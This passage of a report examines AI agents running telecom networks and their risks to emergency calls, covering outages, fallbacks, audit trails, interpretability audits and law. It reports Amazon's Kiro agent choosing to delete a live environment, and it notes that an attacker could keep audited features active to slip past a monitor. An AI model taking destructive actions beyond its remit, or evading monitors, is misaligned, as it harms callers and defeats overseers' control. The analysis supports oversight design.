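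A randomised trial in Copenhagen measured the opposite mistake, in which people disregard a machine that is right. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that listened to emergency calls and estimated every second the likelihood that the patient's heart had stopped. From September 2018 to December 2019, calls in which the estimate passed a threshold were randomly assigned to show or not show an alert to the dispatcher, who was a nurse or paramedic. The alert was conspicuous, but dispatchers could ignore it. If they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once.

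The researchers randomised 5,242 calls and later excluded 4,588, mostly because the national register showed no cardiac arrest. That left 654.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests that dispatchers recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls in which dispatchers began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

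The difference in recognition could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 2 percentage points worse with the alert to 7 points better. Blomberg and colleagues designed the trial to detect an improvement of 10 points, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit. Still, the software had correctly identified a cardiac arrest in all 22 cases that dispatchers missed in the alert group.

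The dispatchers had some reason to be sceptical. In the alert group, 82% of the flagged calls were false alarms. The software also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher could not tell a well-founded alert from a poor one. Following every alert would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances on emergency calls, or about 28 for each extra arrest. An ambulance service might accept this because it would have raised total dispatches by only 2.7%, but a dispatcher who has just seen four false alarms may judge it differently.

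The software also had less room to improve recognition than its accuracy suggests. The trial included only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised about 90% of the cardiac arrests in those calls without help. Across all the calls that the software processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of cardiac arrests, while the software recognised 85%.

Network engineers may find it harder than dispatchers to disagree with an agent. A dispatcher hears the caller directly and can form an independent opinion, while an engineer may know about a fault only through the same measurements that the agent used. The Copenhagen software is old, and a newer system might raise fewer false alarms. People would then have better reason to rely on it, but less practice at catching its mistakes.

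An operator could add test proposals to the review queue to measure how often engineers approve harmful actions and reject sound repairs. If engineers approved 3 of 20 proposals that would cut off emergency calls, the operator would know that approval was a weak safeguard. If they rejected many sound repairs, the agent would be of little use in a storm. The test proposals would have to be impossible to execute, even if an engineer approved them.

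### A route that survives the outage

An engineer may make the right decision but have no way to carry it out. Rogers's management network ran over its core network, so when the core failed, the management network failed too. Remote staff could not reach the routers or read their error logs. Rogers had to send people to the sites, and Xona Partners found that staff took more than two hours to reach even the network operations centre.

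Staff could not easily talk to one another either, because most of them relied on Rogers phones and internet connections. The company sent SIM cards from other operators to its sites, but only about five hours after the outage began.

If an agent had caused that failure, a remote stop command would have had to travel over the network that had just failed. The agent might also have lost its connection, leaving it unable to reverse the change. Or it might have been running at a local site, still connected to the equipment there but out of the engineers' reach. An operator could program such an agent to stop making changes when it loses contact with its supervisors. This would prevent it from doing damage unsupervised, but it would also prevent it from making local repairs in a storm, when contact is most likely to fail.

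Optus had a similar problem in 2023, when in some cases it had to send people to sites around Australia to reconnect or reboot routers by hand, as its spokesperson said in The Nightly's *Optus reveals cause of 12-hour outage*. A remote command would not have been enough for those routers, even if the management network had been working. Optus had at least given some of its staff backup SIM cards for other networks.

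Xona Partners recommended that operators separate their management networks from customer traffic physically and logically, connect operations centres and other critical sites through another company's network, and give essential staff SIM cards from other operators. Rogers told the regulator in July 2025 that it had put all of the review's recommended measures in place, and said a year later that the measures were still working, according to the CRTC's *General Information* page on the outage.

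If an operator uses AI agents, the separate route also has to carry the controls for stopping them. Reaching a router over a satellite link would help little if the agent's stop button, or the system that checks engineers' passwords, depended on the failed network. The agent's ordinary credentials should not work on the separate route. Otherwise, a faulty agent could change or overload the one connection engineers were relying on.

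### Practising without the agent

BT, which connects emergency calls in the United Kingdom, had a backup when its 999 service failed on 25 June 2023. At 6:24 am, a configuration error in a server file began disrupting the system. Call takers' computers restarted when a call arrived, and some calls dropped during transfer to the emergency services. BT could not find the cause, so it tried to switch to its disaster recovery platform.

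BT's first attempt to switch 999 calls to its backup system failed because the instructions were poor and the team did not know the procedure, according to *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) by Ofcom, the UK telecoms regulator. A fault that had affected some calls then became a total outage. A later attempt succeeded at 8:50 am, but the backup struggled with the number of calls, and disruption continued until 4:56 pm. Nearly 14,000 call attempts by 12,392 callers failed.

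Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) found that BT lacked clearly defined and tested procedures and an adequate backup. Better procedures would have shortened the total outage but would not have given the backup more capacity.

Rogers held drills before its 2022 outage, but they did not reveal that it had too few backup SIM cards and no other connection to its operations centre. After the outage, it ran tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency. Xona Partners advised going beyond these exercises. Staff who only discuss switching to a backup may not find out that the password has expired.

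An operator with AI agents could run a useful drill by switching off the agents in one area, blocking the usual management network, and asking the night shift to make test emergency calls and restore a cell. The drill could cause a fault, so the operator would have to start small and choose a quiet time. It should include the people who would really be on duty, because at BT a written procedure and a backup platform were not enough for a team that had little experience of using them.

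Staff also need to keep the skills for tasks the agent has taken over. Bilal and colleagues want long-term studies of whether routine delegation weakens people's ability to diagnose faults and work when the agent fails. They suggest regular manual exercises, training with replays of past incidents, and reviews in which staff reconstruct why a change was made. These measures are sensible but largely untested in this setting.

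Experience from one outage can help staff recover from the next. Rogers learned from an outage in April 2021 to readmit phones gradually, so that they would not overload the network by registering all at once. Staff did this again in July 2022, and Xona Partners credited it with a smoother recovery. By contrast, returning phones overwhelmed AT&T's network in 2024. If an agent had managed Rogers's 2021 recovery, its engineers might have had less experience to draw on in 2022.

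Even skilled engineers could not take over all of an agent's work. Doing 5,000 actions a day by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 833 hours of work daily, or more than 100 eight-hour shifts. The fallback therefore has to involve much less work. An operator could return cells to stored settings known to provide emergency coverage, suspend energy saving, and leave fast adjustments to conventional software. Engineers would then handle only the faults that cut off callers or responders. Video might be slower and power bills higher until the agent returned. Stored settings can also be wrong if a storm has destroyed some of the masts they were designed for, so engineers would have to check coverage.

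Whoever takes over also needs to know where the agent left off. Bilal and colleagues judge a handover by whether another person can learn from it the current explanation of the fault, what remains uncertain, which actions have already been taken, who is responsible for each part, and the next safe step. A long transcript of the agent's work might contain all of this but be no use to someone who has only five minutes to read it.

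### Keeping emergency calls connected

A mobile operator's last fallback is another operator's network. During the Rogers outage, the radio masts stayed on while the core network behind them was down, so many phones stayed connected to Rogers instead of switching to another network for 911 calls, although some newer models did switch.

One remedy is to turn the masts off, which Australian operators call "wilting". Utility Magazine's *Post incident review makes final report on nationwide Optus outage* explains that a mast that has lost its connection to the core network shuts off its signal, so phones look for another network that can carry the emergency call. In the 2023 Optus outage, some 3G masts failed to do this, and the Australian Government's *Bean Review nationwide Optus outage* identifies that failure as the main reason some emergency calls did not connect. BTW Media reports that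 the regulator found 2,145 people could not reach the emergency service.

An AI agent set to maximise coverage might treat a wilted mast as a fault and turn it back on. Callers nearby would again see a good signal from a network that could not connect them. The operator should therefore keep wilting outside the agent's control and make sure it still works when every agent has stopped. The operator should also test that the mast comes back on after the core recovers, since one that stays off would extend the outage.

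Other networks may not have enough capacity for every user. Rogers had more than 10 million mobile subscribers, and Xona Partners could not establish whether competitors could have taken them all, even for calls alone. In remote areas there may be no other mast within range. Wilting also does not help fixed lines. The Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage* reports that Optus confirmed its landlines could not make emergency calls during the 2023 outage.

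The official review of that outage recommended comprehensive testing of networks and phones to ensure that callers can reach 000. The Australian Government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Yet emergency calls on Optus's network failed again in September 2025, this time while ordinary calls still worked, so testing has to cover partial failures as well as total ones.

When a network fails, callers can sometimes reach emergency services through another one by removing the phone's SIM card, or by staying on the line while the phone searches for a network. Xona Partners found that Rogers did not tell its customers about either option during the outage. Rogers posted its first public message on Twitter more than four hours after the network began to fail, and many of the people who needed it had no internet connection to read it.

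## Audit trails and the investigation of failures

Human error in changing router settings caused the Rogers outage of 2022, and the routers' logs eventually helped to explain it. If an AI agent had made the change, the logs would still have shown the new setting and the time, but not what data the agent relied on, what it had permission to do, or whether anyone had approved the change. To record these details, an operator needs an audit trail, a protected record that outsiders can use to reconstruct the decision.

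### What a record must hold

Bilal and colleagues propose a minimum record containing the version of the policy in force, the evidence the agent retrieved and its origin, each tool call with its inputs and outputs, the proposed and executed changes, and the results of the checks that allowed the change. The record omits the model version, which investigators need to rerun the decision. It also omits human decisions, although Bilal and colleagues separately ask operators to log acceptance, modification, rejection, override and emergency bypass as different events.

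The table shows an invented record with those additions. An energy-saving agent switches off cell 117 at night after finding that neighbouring cell 118 covers the same area.

| Field | Sample content |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 May, 02:14:07.31; clock accurate to 0.05 seconds |
| Agent | Energy agent E7, working for the network planning team |
| Model and instructions | Model version 4.2.1; instruction set 19 |
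| Permissions in force | Energy policy 12: may switch off cells in the northern district from midnight to 5 am if a neighbour covers the area |
| Data seen | Four phones connected to cell 117; coverage map of 3 April |
| Tool calls and results | Traffic query: 4 phones. Coverage query: cell 118 covers the area |
| Proposed change | Move the phones to cell 118, then switch off cell 117 |
| Checks | Permitted hours: pass. Coverage by a neighbour: pass, using the map of 3 April |
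| Human decisions | Duty engineer approved after 9 seconds; no modification or override |
| Executed change | Cell 117's power cut from 20 watts to 0 |
| Result, added at 02:15 | Two phones connected to cell 118; two lost their signal |

On 20 April, an engineer had tilted cell 118's antenna down, and nobody had updated the map. At 02:19, someone whose phone had been disconnected tried to call 911 and failed. A log of settings alone would show only that an agent had cut the power. From this record, an outsider can also see that the agent stayed within its permissions, that the coverage check used the same outdated map as the agent, and that the engineer spent nine seconds on a proposal that described the area as covered.

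The operator also has to keep a copy of the map as it was when the agent used it. If the record only refers to "the coverage map" and someone corrects the map the next morning, investigators will open the corrected version and wrongly conclude that the agent ignored it. Bilal and colleagues suggest recording each piece of evidence with its source, its date, how far the operator trusts it, and the query that produced it.

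Separate labels for approved, changed and rejected proposals show which decisions humans made. If the engineer had changed the proposal so that cell 117 ran at half power, but the log contained only the word "approved", the agent would get the credit or blame for the engineer's setting. A record of three rejected proposals to switch off cell 117 in the previous week would also be useful, because it would suggest that some engineers already knew about the coverage gap.

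Detailed records create a privacy problem, because network data can include customers' identities and movements. Bilal and colleagues warn that rare patterns can identify people even in anonymised data, and one phone on a rural cell at 2 am is such a pattern. They recommend limits on how long operators keep this data, but a family may not complain about a failed call until weeks later. Within the retention period set by law, an operator could keep the full record under restricted access and give most staff a version without the callers' details.

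### Protecting the record from changes

Someone who fears blame may want to edit the log. Bilal and colleagues recommend a hash chain, which makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on that entry's content and on the previous entry's fingerprint.

Simple arithmetic can show the principle. Suppose the chain starts from an agreed value of 100, and the rule is to multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add a number from the new entry, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The last column shows the result if someone later changes the map's age from 41 days to 1 day to make the approval look more reasonable.

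| Entry | Content | Calculation before division | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phones connected: 4 | 100 × 31 + 4 = 3,104 | 113 | 113 |
| 2 | Age of map in days: 41 | 113 × 31 + 41 = 3,544 | 553 | 513 |
| 3 | New power in watts: 0 | 553 × 31 + 0 = 17,143 | 194 | 948 |

If the forger leaves the old fingerprints in place, anyone who repeats the arithmetic will see that entry 2 no longer matches its fingerprint. This toy rule has only 997 possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily adjust entry 3 until the chain ended in 194 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints and no known practical way to forge a match.

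A forger who controls the whole log can still recalculate every fingerprint after an edit, or delete the last few entries. To guard against this, the operator could send the latest fingerprint to an outside body every minute. If the original chain ended in 194, the outside body would hold that number and could tell that a chain ending in 948 was not the original. The fingerprint discloses nothing about callers, so the outside body does not need access to their data.

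A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false when written or an event that was never logged. The tool that carries out a command should therefore write the log entry, not the agent that requested the command. The agent might need permission to add its own notes, but it should not have permission to edit or delete anything in the log.

Investigators must also put entries from different systems in order. Suppose that one of the four phones was on an emergency call. The call centre's clock shows that the call dropped at 02:14:05, two seconds before the operator's clock shows cell 117 switching off. That order would clear the agent, but if each clock could be wrong by two seconds, the call may have dropped anywhere from six seconds before the switch-off to two seconds after it. The order is certain only when the gap between the two timestamps is larger than the sum of the possible clock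 errors. If both clocks were accurate to 0.05 seconds, a two-second gap would be enough to establish that the call dropped first.

### What emergency call centres already log

In the United States, some of this logging already exists in the networks that receive emergency calls. The National Emergency Number Association (NENA) publishes i3, a standard for carrying emergency calls over internet-based networks. According to NENA's *Logging Service*, every element of an i3 emergency network logs significant events, both inside and outside call centres. The logging service must record voice, text and other media, and recording should start as early as possible, even before a call taker answers.

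Several agencies may handle one incident, and each can run its own log. NENA's *NG9-1-1 Guide for 9-1-1 Authorities* (2020) describes a standard search that lets an authority reconstruct a call's entire record even if its parts are stored on different suppliers' systems. Investigators can then use timestamps and shared identifiers to work out roughly what staff knew at each point.

The interface specification *Logging Service (1.2.1)* lists about 60 types of event, including transfers, routing decisions, location queries and failed recordings. Each entry carries a digital signature, and investigators can search by call, incident, time or area. None of the event types is specifically for an AI tool call or a person's approval of one. One type covers changes in an "agent's" state, but call centres have long used that word for their staff. If an AI call taker wrongly treated a caller's chest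 pain as routine, the log could hold the whole conversation but have no standard place for the AI's model version or instructions.

New York State's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* require call centres to have equipment that lets their 911 systems, dispatch systems and recorders use the same time source. NENA has a separate clock standard for older centres, and i3 has its own rules on time. These rules don't synchronise a call centre's clocks with those of the agent that switched off cell 117, unless the operator uses an equally accurate time source.

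A log can also fail when investigators most need it. According to *NG9-1-1 Event Logging*, the documentation for a software library, the i3 standard requires each element to be able to send its events to at least two logging servers. The library checks each server every five seconds. If a server stops responding, the library stops sending events to it and does not store them for later, because a long queue could fill the computer's memory. Those events are then recorded only on the other server. If the same outage disables both servers, the events during it are lost, so an operator using this arrangement for its agents should put the second server on a separate network.

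The more serious gap is that NENA's logging begins only when a call reaches the emergency network, so it misses calls that fail inside the operator's network, as those lost in the 2025 Optus outage did. Only the operator's own records can show that such calls were made.

### Handovers between suppliers' agents

NENA's search works because different suppliers' equipment logs the same events in the same format, but suppliers of network agents do not yet share one. Suppose one supplier's planning agent decides that cell 117 can be off overnight and asks another supplier's radio agent to switch it off. The planning agent's log contains the reason and the old map, under request number 8841. The radio agent's log contains the command under a different number, with "planning system" as its source. If the planning agent was only 70% confident that cell 118 covered the area but its message said just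 "covered", the radio agent's log does not show that uncertainty. An investigator with only the second supplier's records would find a valid request and a correctly executed command.

TM Forum's *Agent Fabric*, a project several companies demonstrated in June 2026, aims to close this gap. It builds on A2A, a Linux Foundation protocol for messages between agents, and adds a fixed structure for telecoms tasks so that the receiving agent interprets a request as the sender meant it. The agents agree on whether a target is feasible before they start work, and follow playbooks the operator has approved. A gateway blocks communication outside the permitted types, including free-text commands. The system records every exchange between suppliers' agents in a log meant to be tamper-proof, attributes each action to an agent, and lets the operator replay the sequence.

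The project has released working parts of the system as open-source software, so suppliers can adopt the format without buying it from a competitor. In demonstrations, the system managed faults across several parts of a network, handled complaints from business customers, and set up new business services, all without handing work to a person. The team projects that faults could be repaired up to 80% faster, but TM Forum reports no test of whether an outsider could use the log to explain a failed repair.

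The shared log would connect request 8841 to the radio agent's command. It would include the map's age only if the planning agent put that in its message, because the log covers only exchanges between agents. An investigator would still need both suppliers' internal records to see what each agent did between those exchanges.

### A second agent that looks inside the first

Even complete records from every supplier show only a model's inputs and outputs. A model's written reasoning often omits shortcuts the model used, so it cannot prove why the model acted as it did.

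In *Can We Trust AI in 6G?*, Jiang, Huang and Wang (2026) propose examining the model's internal activity instead. In their "audit-native" network, a verification agent monitors the decision-making agents and can block their decisions, but it cannot change the network itself.

The main example is the handover of a moving phone from one cell to the next. Under the mobile standard, the network considers a handover when the neighbouring cell's signal exceeds the current cell's by a set margin. If the current signal is −100 dBm, the neighbour's is −95 dBm and the margin is 4 decibels, the condition holds because the difference is 5 decibels. A short program can check this condition for any set of measurements without AI.

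The researchers run many such cases through the model and look for features (recurring patterns in its internal activity) that are strong when the condition holds and weak when it does not. They isolate these features with a sparse autoencoder, a smaller model that separates the activity into parts. They then remove the features to see whether the model's decisions depend on them.

During operation, the verification agent would check the relevant features each time the model made a decision. If the handover condition holds but the features are inactive, the model has reached its answer in some other way, which Jiang and colleagues call a shortcut. If the features are active but the model decides against a handover, they call the error a routing failure. The operator can either monitor how often these failures happen or let the audit block such decisions and fall back on conventional software.

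To test the idea, Jiang and colleagues adapted Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to answer questions about signals recorded on 4G networks. Of their 5,000 tasks, they used 500 to adapt the model, 3,500 to train the autoencoder and 1,000 for testing. They found features for 12 of the 15 concepts they looked for. Removing these features from the model's last layer cut its accuracy from 59.2% to 4.2%, while removing the same number of random features cut it only to 46.8%.

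Removing 58 handover features lowered accuracy on handover tasks from 96% to 0%, but lowered it by only 8.5 percentage points on other tasks. Removing 58 random features changed accuracy by less than 2 points on either set of tasks. This is good evidence that the model's correct handover answers depended on the handover features.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the audit would work in a network, because it tested the link between features and answers, not the verification agent's ability to catch bad decisions. Jiang and colleagues have not measured how often real decisions are shortcuts or how often shortcuts are wrong, so an operator cannot predict how many alerts would be useful. They also have not measured how much delay the blocking mode would add. The method works only on language models, and an update to the model can make the list of features obsolete. An attacker who knew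 the list could keep the right features active while the model decided on some other basis.

Finding the features also doesn't show that a model is competent. Across eight models, between 45% and 52% of the active features matched a concept, even though two of the models answered fewer than one task in ten correctly.

The decision on cell 117 would probably have passed the audit. The agent correctly applied the rule that a neighbour must cover the area, so any features for that rule should have been active. Its mistake came from the map, and a search of its internal activity would not reveal that somebody had tilted an antenna on 20 April.

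### Reconstructing a failure

An investigation of cell 117 would begin once engineers had restored coverage, and staff would first secure the records. They would suspend automatic deletion, copy the logs from both servers, and compare the latest fingerprints with those held outside the company. They would also save the old map and ask the supplier to preserve the exact model version, because suppliers retire old versions. Restarting equipment can erase its temporary memory, so engineers should save that memory before a restart if they can do so without delaying the repair.

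The investigators could then replay the decision by placing the model in a sandbox and giving it the recorded tool results, so that it had the same information as it did that night. A language model can respond differently to identical inputs, so a single rerun proves little. The next table gives invented results for 40 runs under each set of conditions.

| What the investigators change | Runs in which cell 117 goes off | What the result suggests |
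|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38 of 40 | The decision was typical of this agent |
| Use an up-to-date map | 2 of 40 | The old map contributed to the failure |
| Use the previous model version with the old map | 37 of 40 | The latest model update was probably not to blame |
| Add a rule that rejects maps more than a week old | 0 of 40 | A simple check would have prevented the failure |

Updating the map would almost always have prevented the failure, and so would a rule against old maps, so these results would not identify a single root cause. The investigators would need to ask who was supposed to update the map after the antenna moved, and who decided the coverage check could accept a map of any age. They could also show the original proposal to several other engineers. If most of them also approved it, the engineer on duty had made an ordinary decision with the information available.

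The investigators must also test explanations that don't involve the agent. The call at 02:19 might have failed because the phone was faulty, or because another operator's network should have carried it and didn't. If other phones on the same stretch of road reached 911 through another operator's mast, the loss of cell 117 would explain only part of the failure.

A useful public report would give the sequence of events, the model and policy versions, the replay results, and any disagreement between the investigators and the companies. It would leave out callers' identities and details that could help an attacker. If a company publishes only its conclusion, outsiders cannot check whether it tested any other explanation.

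### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows what happens without such a report. Customers in part of mainland China lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending. The outage did not affect emergency calls. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had been involved.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a report in which four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change the system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and no second person had to approve the changes. A senior AWS employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

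Amazon published a rebuttal saying the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". It called the interruption brief, reported no customer inquiries about it, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon had also told reporters that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

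Amazon also disputed the claim that a second outage had affected AWS, calling it "entirely false". A spokesperson later explained that the outage had happened elsewhere in Amazon, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. The dispute was about which part of the company had the outage, but Amazon's short denial could easily have left readers thinking that nothing had happened.

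Both explanations of the December outage can be true. If the press account is right, Kiro decided to make the deletion, and its excessive permissions allowed it to. Either narrower permissions or a better decision by Kiro would have prevented the outage. Even if any tool could have caused the problem, as Amazon claims, other tools or engineers working by hand might have been less likely to cause it.

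A replay could test that. If, say, Kiro chose to delete the environment in 30 of 40 runs, but only 1 of 20 engineers did so with the same task and permissions, Kiro's judgement would clearly be part of the cause. Amazon would have a much stronger case if most of the engineers also chose to delete it, or if the record showed that the original engineer had told Kiro to do so.

The record of human decisions would matter just as much. AWS told Capacity that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action (*AWS outage linked to its own AI tools*, 2026). The public accounts don't establish whether Kiro asked this time, whether the engineer agreed, or whether someone had turned the default off. Each possibility would point to a different failure. Amazon wrote a detailed review of the outage but kept it internal, and its public rebuttal did not address whether Kiro had chosen the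 deletion.

Both accounts have weaknesses, since Amazon sells Kiro and has a commercial reason to protect its reputation, and the press account relies on unnamed employees. On the available evidence, the most likely explanation is excessive permissions combined with a bad decision by the agent. Amazon's remedy fits that explanation, because it now requires peer review for access to live systems, which gives a second person a chance to stop a mistake by either an engineer or an agent.

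### Who should investigate

Operators usually investigate their own outages first, as Amazon did. Regulators and independent bodies can also investigate, but each needs a different kind of access to the supplier's model.

| Investigator | Main advantage | Main weakness | Access needed to the supplier's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Has the logs and the engineers from the first hour | Has a reputation and possible claims to protect | A contractual right to the supplier's logs and to reruns of the exact version |
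| The regulator | Can demand evidence and impose penalties | Staff may be guarded with a body that can punish their employer; its own rules may have contributed | Legal power over suppliers as well as operators, including suppliers abroad |
| An independent body | Has no stake in the outcome | Needs expertise, funding and legal powers before the failure | The exact version, with freedom to change its inputs and examine its internal activity |

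An outside reviewer's independence is limited by the terms of the appointment. The Optus board commissioned the Schott review and decided when to release it. The FCC decided for itself what to publish about AT&T, but that case involved no AI supplier. If a model from a company without a telecoms licence had caused the failure, the FCC might have had to rely on whatever information AT&T could get from that company.

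The international rules for investigating aviation accidents, Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, make preventing future accidents the sole objective and keep investigations separate from proceedings about blame or liability. This is meant to encourage pilots and engineers to speak openly to investigators, who cannot punish them. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board invites airlines and manufacturers to contribute technical experts but reaches its own conclusion about the probable cause. US law does not allow the board's accident reports to be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

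A similar body for emergency communications could involve the operator and the AI supplier without letting either write the findings. The regulator could collect evidence for its own case in parallel, so a company that cooperated with the safety investigation could still face a penalty. Aviation's model would not transfer completely, because aircraft accidents are rare and obvious, while networks have faults every day and some lost calls go unnoticed. The body would need a threshold for opening an investigation, such as any agent action that blocks emergency calls across a whole town. It would also need operators to keep standard records before a failure, as airlines do with flight recorders.

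If suppliers object that an investigation would expose valuable models, investigators could run the model on the supplier's own computers, under supervision, instead of taking a copy, and publish only the results. For most questions, such as whether the outdated map changed the agent's decision, they would need to control the inputs and see the outputs. The method that Jiang and colleagues propose also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a remote service that returns only text doesn't provide.

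Investigators would also need to know that the supplier had given them the right model. A supplier could replace version 4.2.1 with a corrected version, deliberately or by mistake, and the replay would then show no fault. To guard against this, the supplier could calculate a fingerprint of the model file when the operator first installs it and deposit it with an outside body. After a failure, investigators could calculate the fingerprint of the file they received and compare it with the deposited one before the first replay.

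## Duties and liability under telecommunications and civil law

Telecommunications law puts the duty to connect emergency calls on the company that supplies the phone service or runs the network. In Australia, that duty applies in much the same way whether an engineer or an AI agent caused the failure. To get compensation, a caller's family usually has to prove much more than that the call failed, and even repeated replays of the agent's decision may not establish who must pay.

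### Australia's duty to carry the call

Sections 15 and 19 of the Emergency Call Service Determination matter most. Section 15 requires a company that supplies a phone service to give anyone who dials 000 on it access to the emergency call service. Section 19 requires the company to ensure that the call reaches the point where Telstra's 000 answering service takes over. Neither section mentions care or fault, so a company can breach both even if its staff behaved sensibly.

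The main exception is for "a matter beyond the control" of the company that damages its technical ability to carry the call. The Determination, published on the Federal Register of Legislation, gives examples including a power cut at the customer's home, a line damaged by a third party, and an attack that floods the network with traffic. The attack counts only if the company took reasonable measures against it. An AI agent is unlike a damaged line because the company chose it, gave it credentials and could have stopped it. The company might argue that a supplier's update contained a fault no reasonable test would have found. That argument is untested, and the listed examples give it little support.

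ACMA registered a new version of section 19 in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November, six weeks after the Optus outage. It requires network owners to ensure that their networks "are configured to carry an emergency call", and network agents change those configurations.

Operators must also report major outages, which are unplanned outages that last more than an hour and affect at least 100,000 services, or all of a company's services in a state or territory. If a major outage affects emergency calls, the operator must update the emergency services, ACMA and others at least every six hours on the first day. Within 45 days of restoring service, it must report the cause, the failed emergency calls it has identified, and a plan to prevent a repeat. Operators must give live updates on smaller outages only in regional and remote areas. If an agent cut off 20,000 phones in central Sydney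 for two hours, the operator would normally not have to give live updates or file a report, though it would still have breached sections 15 and 19 if any emergency calls failed.

Operators must give ACMA six months' notice of some network changes, such as closing an old generation of mobile technology. The rule applies only if a change will "fundamentally and adversely" alter how the network carries emergency calls. An operator that expects an agent to improve its network could therefore put the agent in charge of live settings without giving notice.

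### The case against Optus Mobile

ACMA's July 2026 case over the 2025 outage relies on both sections. For each of the 1,005 alleged breaches, the court can impose up to A$250,000:

1,005 × A$250,000 = A$251.25 million

The alleged breaches outnumber the 605 attempted calls, presumably because one lost call can breach both sections. ACMA has also asked the Federal Court to declare that Optus Mobile broke the law. No ruling has become public.

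The penalty will probably be far below the maximum. Australian courts can treat breaches that arise from one mistake as a single course of conduct, and they check that the total is proportionate. Most of these alleged breaches stem from one locked gateway. However, Optus had another major outage less than two years earlier, which ACMA gives as one reason for going to court.

Optus companies paid more than A$12 million for the 2023 outage through infringement notices, which let a company pay a set sum without a court case. Davis (2024), in *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability*, puts the number of failed emergency calls at around 2,700, so the penalty was about A$4,400 per call. That is less than 2% of the maximum the court can impose for each breach in the 2025 case. The original count of failed calls was only 228. If penalties rise with the number of lost calls,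 an operator has a financial reason not to search for them thoroughly, and it may be the only one that holds the records.

The Parliament of Australia's *Telecommunications Legislation Amendment (Triple Zero Custodian and Emergency Calling Powers) Act 2025* (2025) has since raised the maximum penalty a court can impose to A$30 million for each breach from 31 October 2025. Nine breaches would now carry a higher maximum penalty than all 1,005 breaches in the Optus case. In September 2026 another Optus outage blocked 46 emergency calls, according to Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026). If each call counted as one breach, the maximum penalty would be A$1.38 billion.

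The maximum is too high to indicate the likely penalty, which depends more on how the judge views the operator's conduct. If two operators' agents each lost 46 calls, both operators would have breached the rules, but a judge could reasonably impose a smaller penalty on one that had tested its agent, restricted its permissions and stopped it within minutes.

### The Triple Zero Custodian

The 2025 Act also gave legal powers to the Triple Zero Custodian, the head of the communications department, who oversees the emergency call service from end to end. The Custodian cannot fine anyone but can ask ACMA to issue a written direction, which ACMA must normally do within seven days and in the terms requested. A company that ignores the direction faces the same maximum penalty of A$30 million.

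A direction can require information about how a company installs, operates, maintains or tests software used for emergency calls. The Custodian could use one to obtain an agent's test results before a failure, or its logs afterwards. But the Custodian can direct only network owners, phone companies and emergency answering services such as Telstra's. It cannot direct an agent's supplier unless the supplier also holds one of those roles, so it may get only what the operator already has or can demand from the supplier under their contract.

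The Custodian can also refer a matter to ACMA, which has 30 days to decide whether to investigate. The Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian progress report March 2025 to 31 January 2026* (2026) describes twice-yearly testing, a simulated outage in October 2025, and plans for a pilot that would let people text emergency services.

The government is also reviewing the Triple Zero laws. A submission from the consumer body ACCAN, *Triple Zero Legislative and Regulatory Review* (2026), asks for minimum standards for mobile service and for public reporting of detailed data on emergency calls. With that data, people outside the industry could see whether lost calls became more common after an operator introduced AI agents.

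### Duties in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom

The FCC requires US mobile operators to transmit every 911 call, but its main reliability rule applies to companies that route 911 calls or deliver them directly to emergency call centres. An official at each company must certify every year that the company has taken reasonable measures on independent circuits, backup power and network monitoring. The rule excludes a mobile operator that only passes its calls to such a company. An AI agent's mistake in that operator's core network could therefore stop thousands of 911 calls without affecting anything the certification covers.

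Under the FCC's reporting rules as of 2025, a mobile operator had to report any outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and potentially affected 900,000 user-minutes (the number of users multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes). A 30-minute outage potentially affecting 30,000 users would meet that threshold. The operator had two hours to notify the FCC, 72 hours to send an initial report and 30 days to send a final one. It also had to warn emergency call centres within 30 minutes of discovering an outage that could affect them. The FCC presumes that these reports are confidential, so the public rarely sees them.

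In the EU, the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 requires member states to ensure that voice providers take "all necessary measures" to keep access to emergency services uninterrupted. Each country puts this duty into its own law and sets its own penalties. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Code with the Digital Networks Act, which would apply directly in every member state.

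NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, adds duties for senior management. It covers any event that compromises the availability of a service, so an agent's mistake can count as an incident even without an attacker. An operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification.

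NIS2 also requires an operator's management body to approve the measures for controlling these risks, oversee them and undergo training. National law must make it possible to hold members of that body liable for breaches. If other enforcement fails, authorities can seek to have the chief executive temporarily barred from managing the operator. Directors who let an agent change a live network would therefore have to approve the safeguards and understand them well enough to explain them to a regulator.

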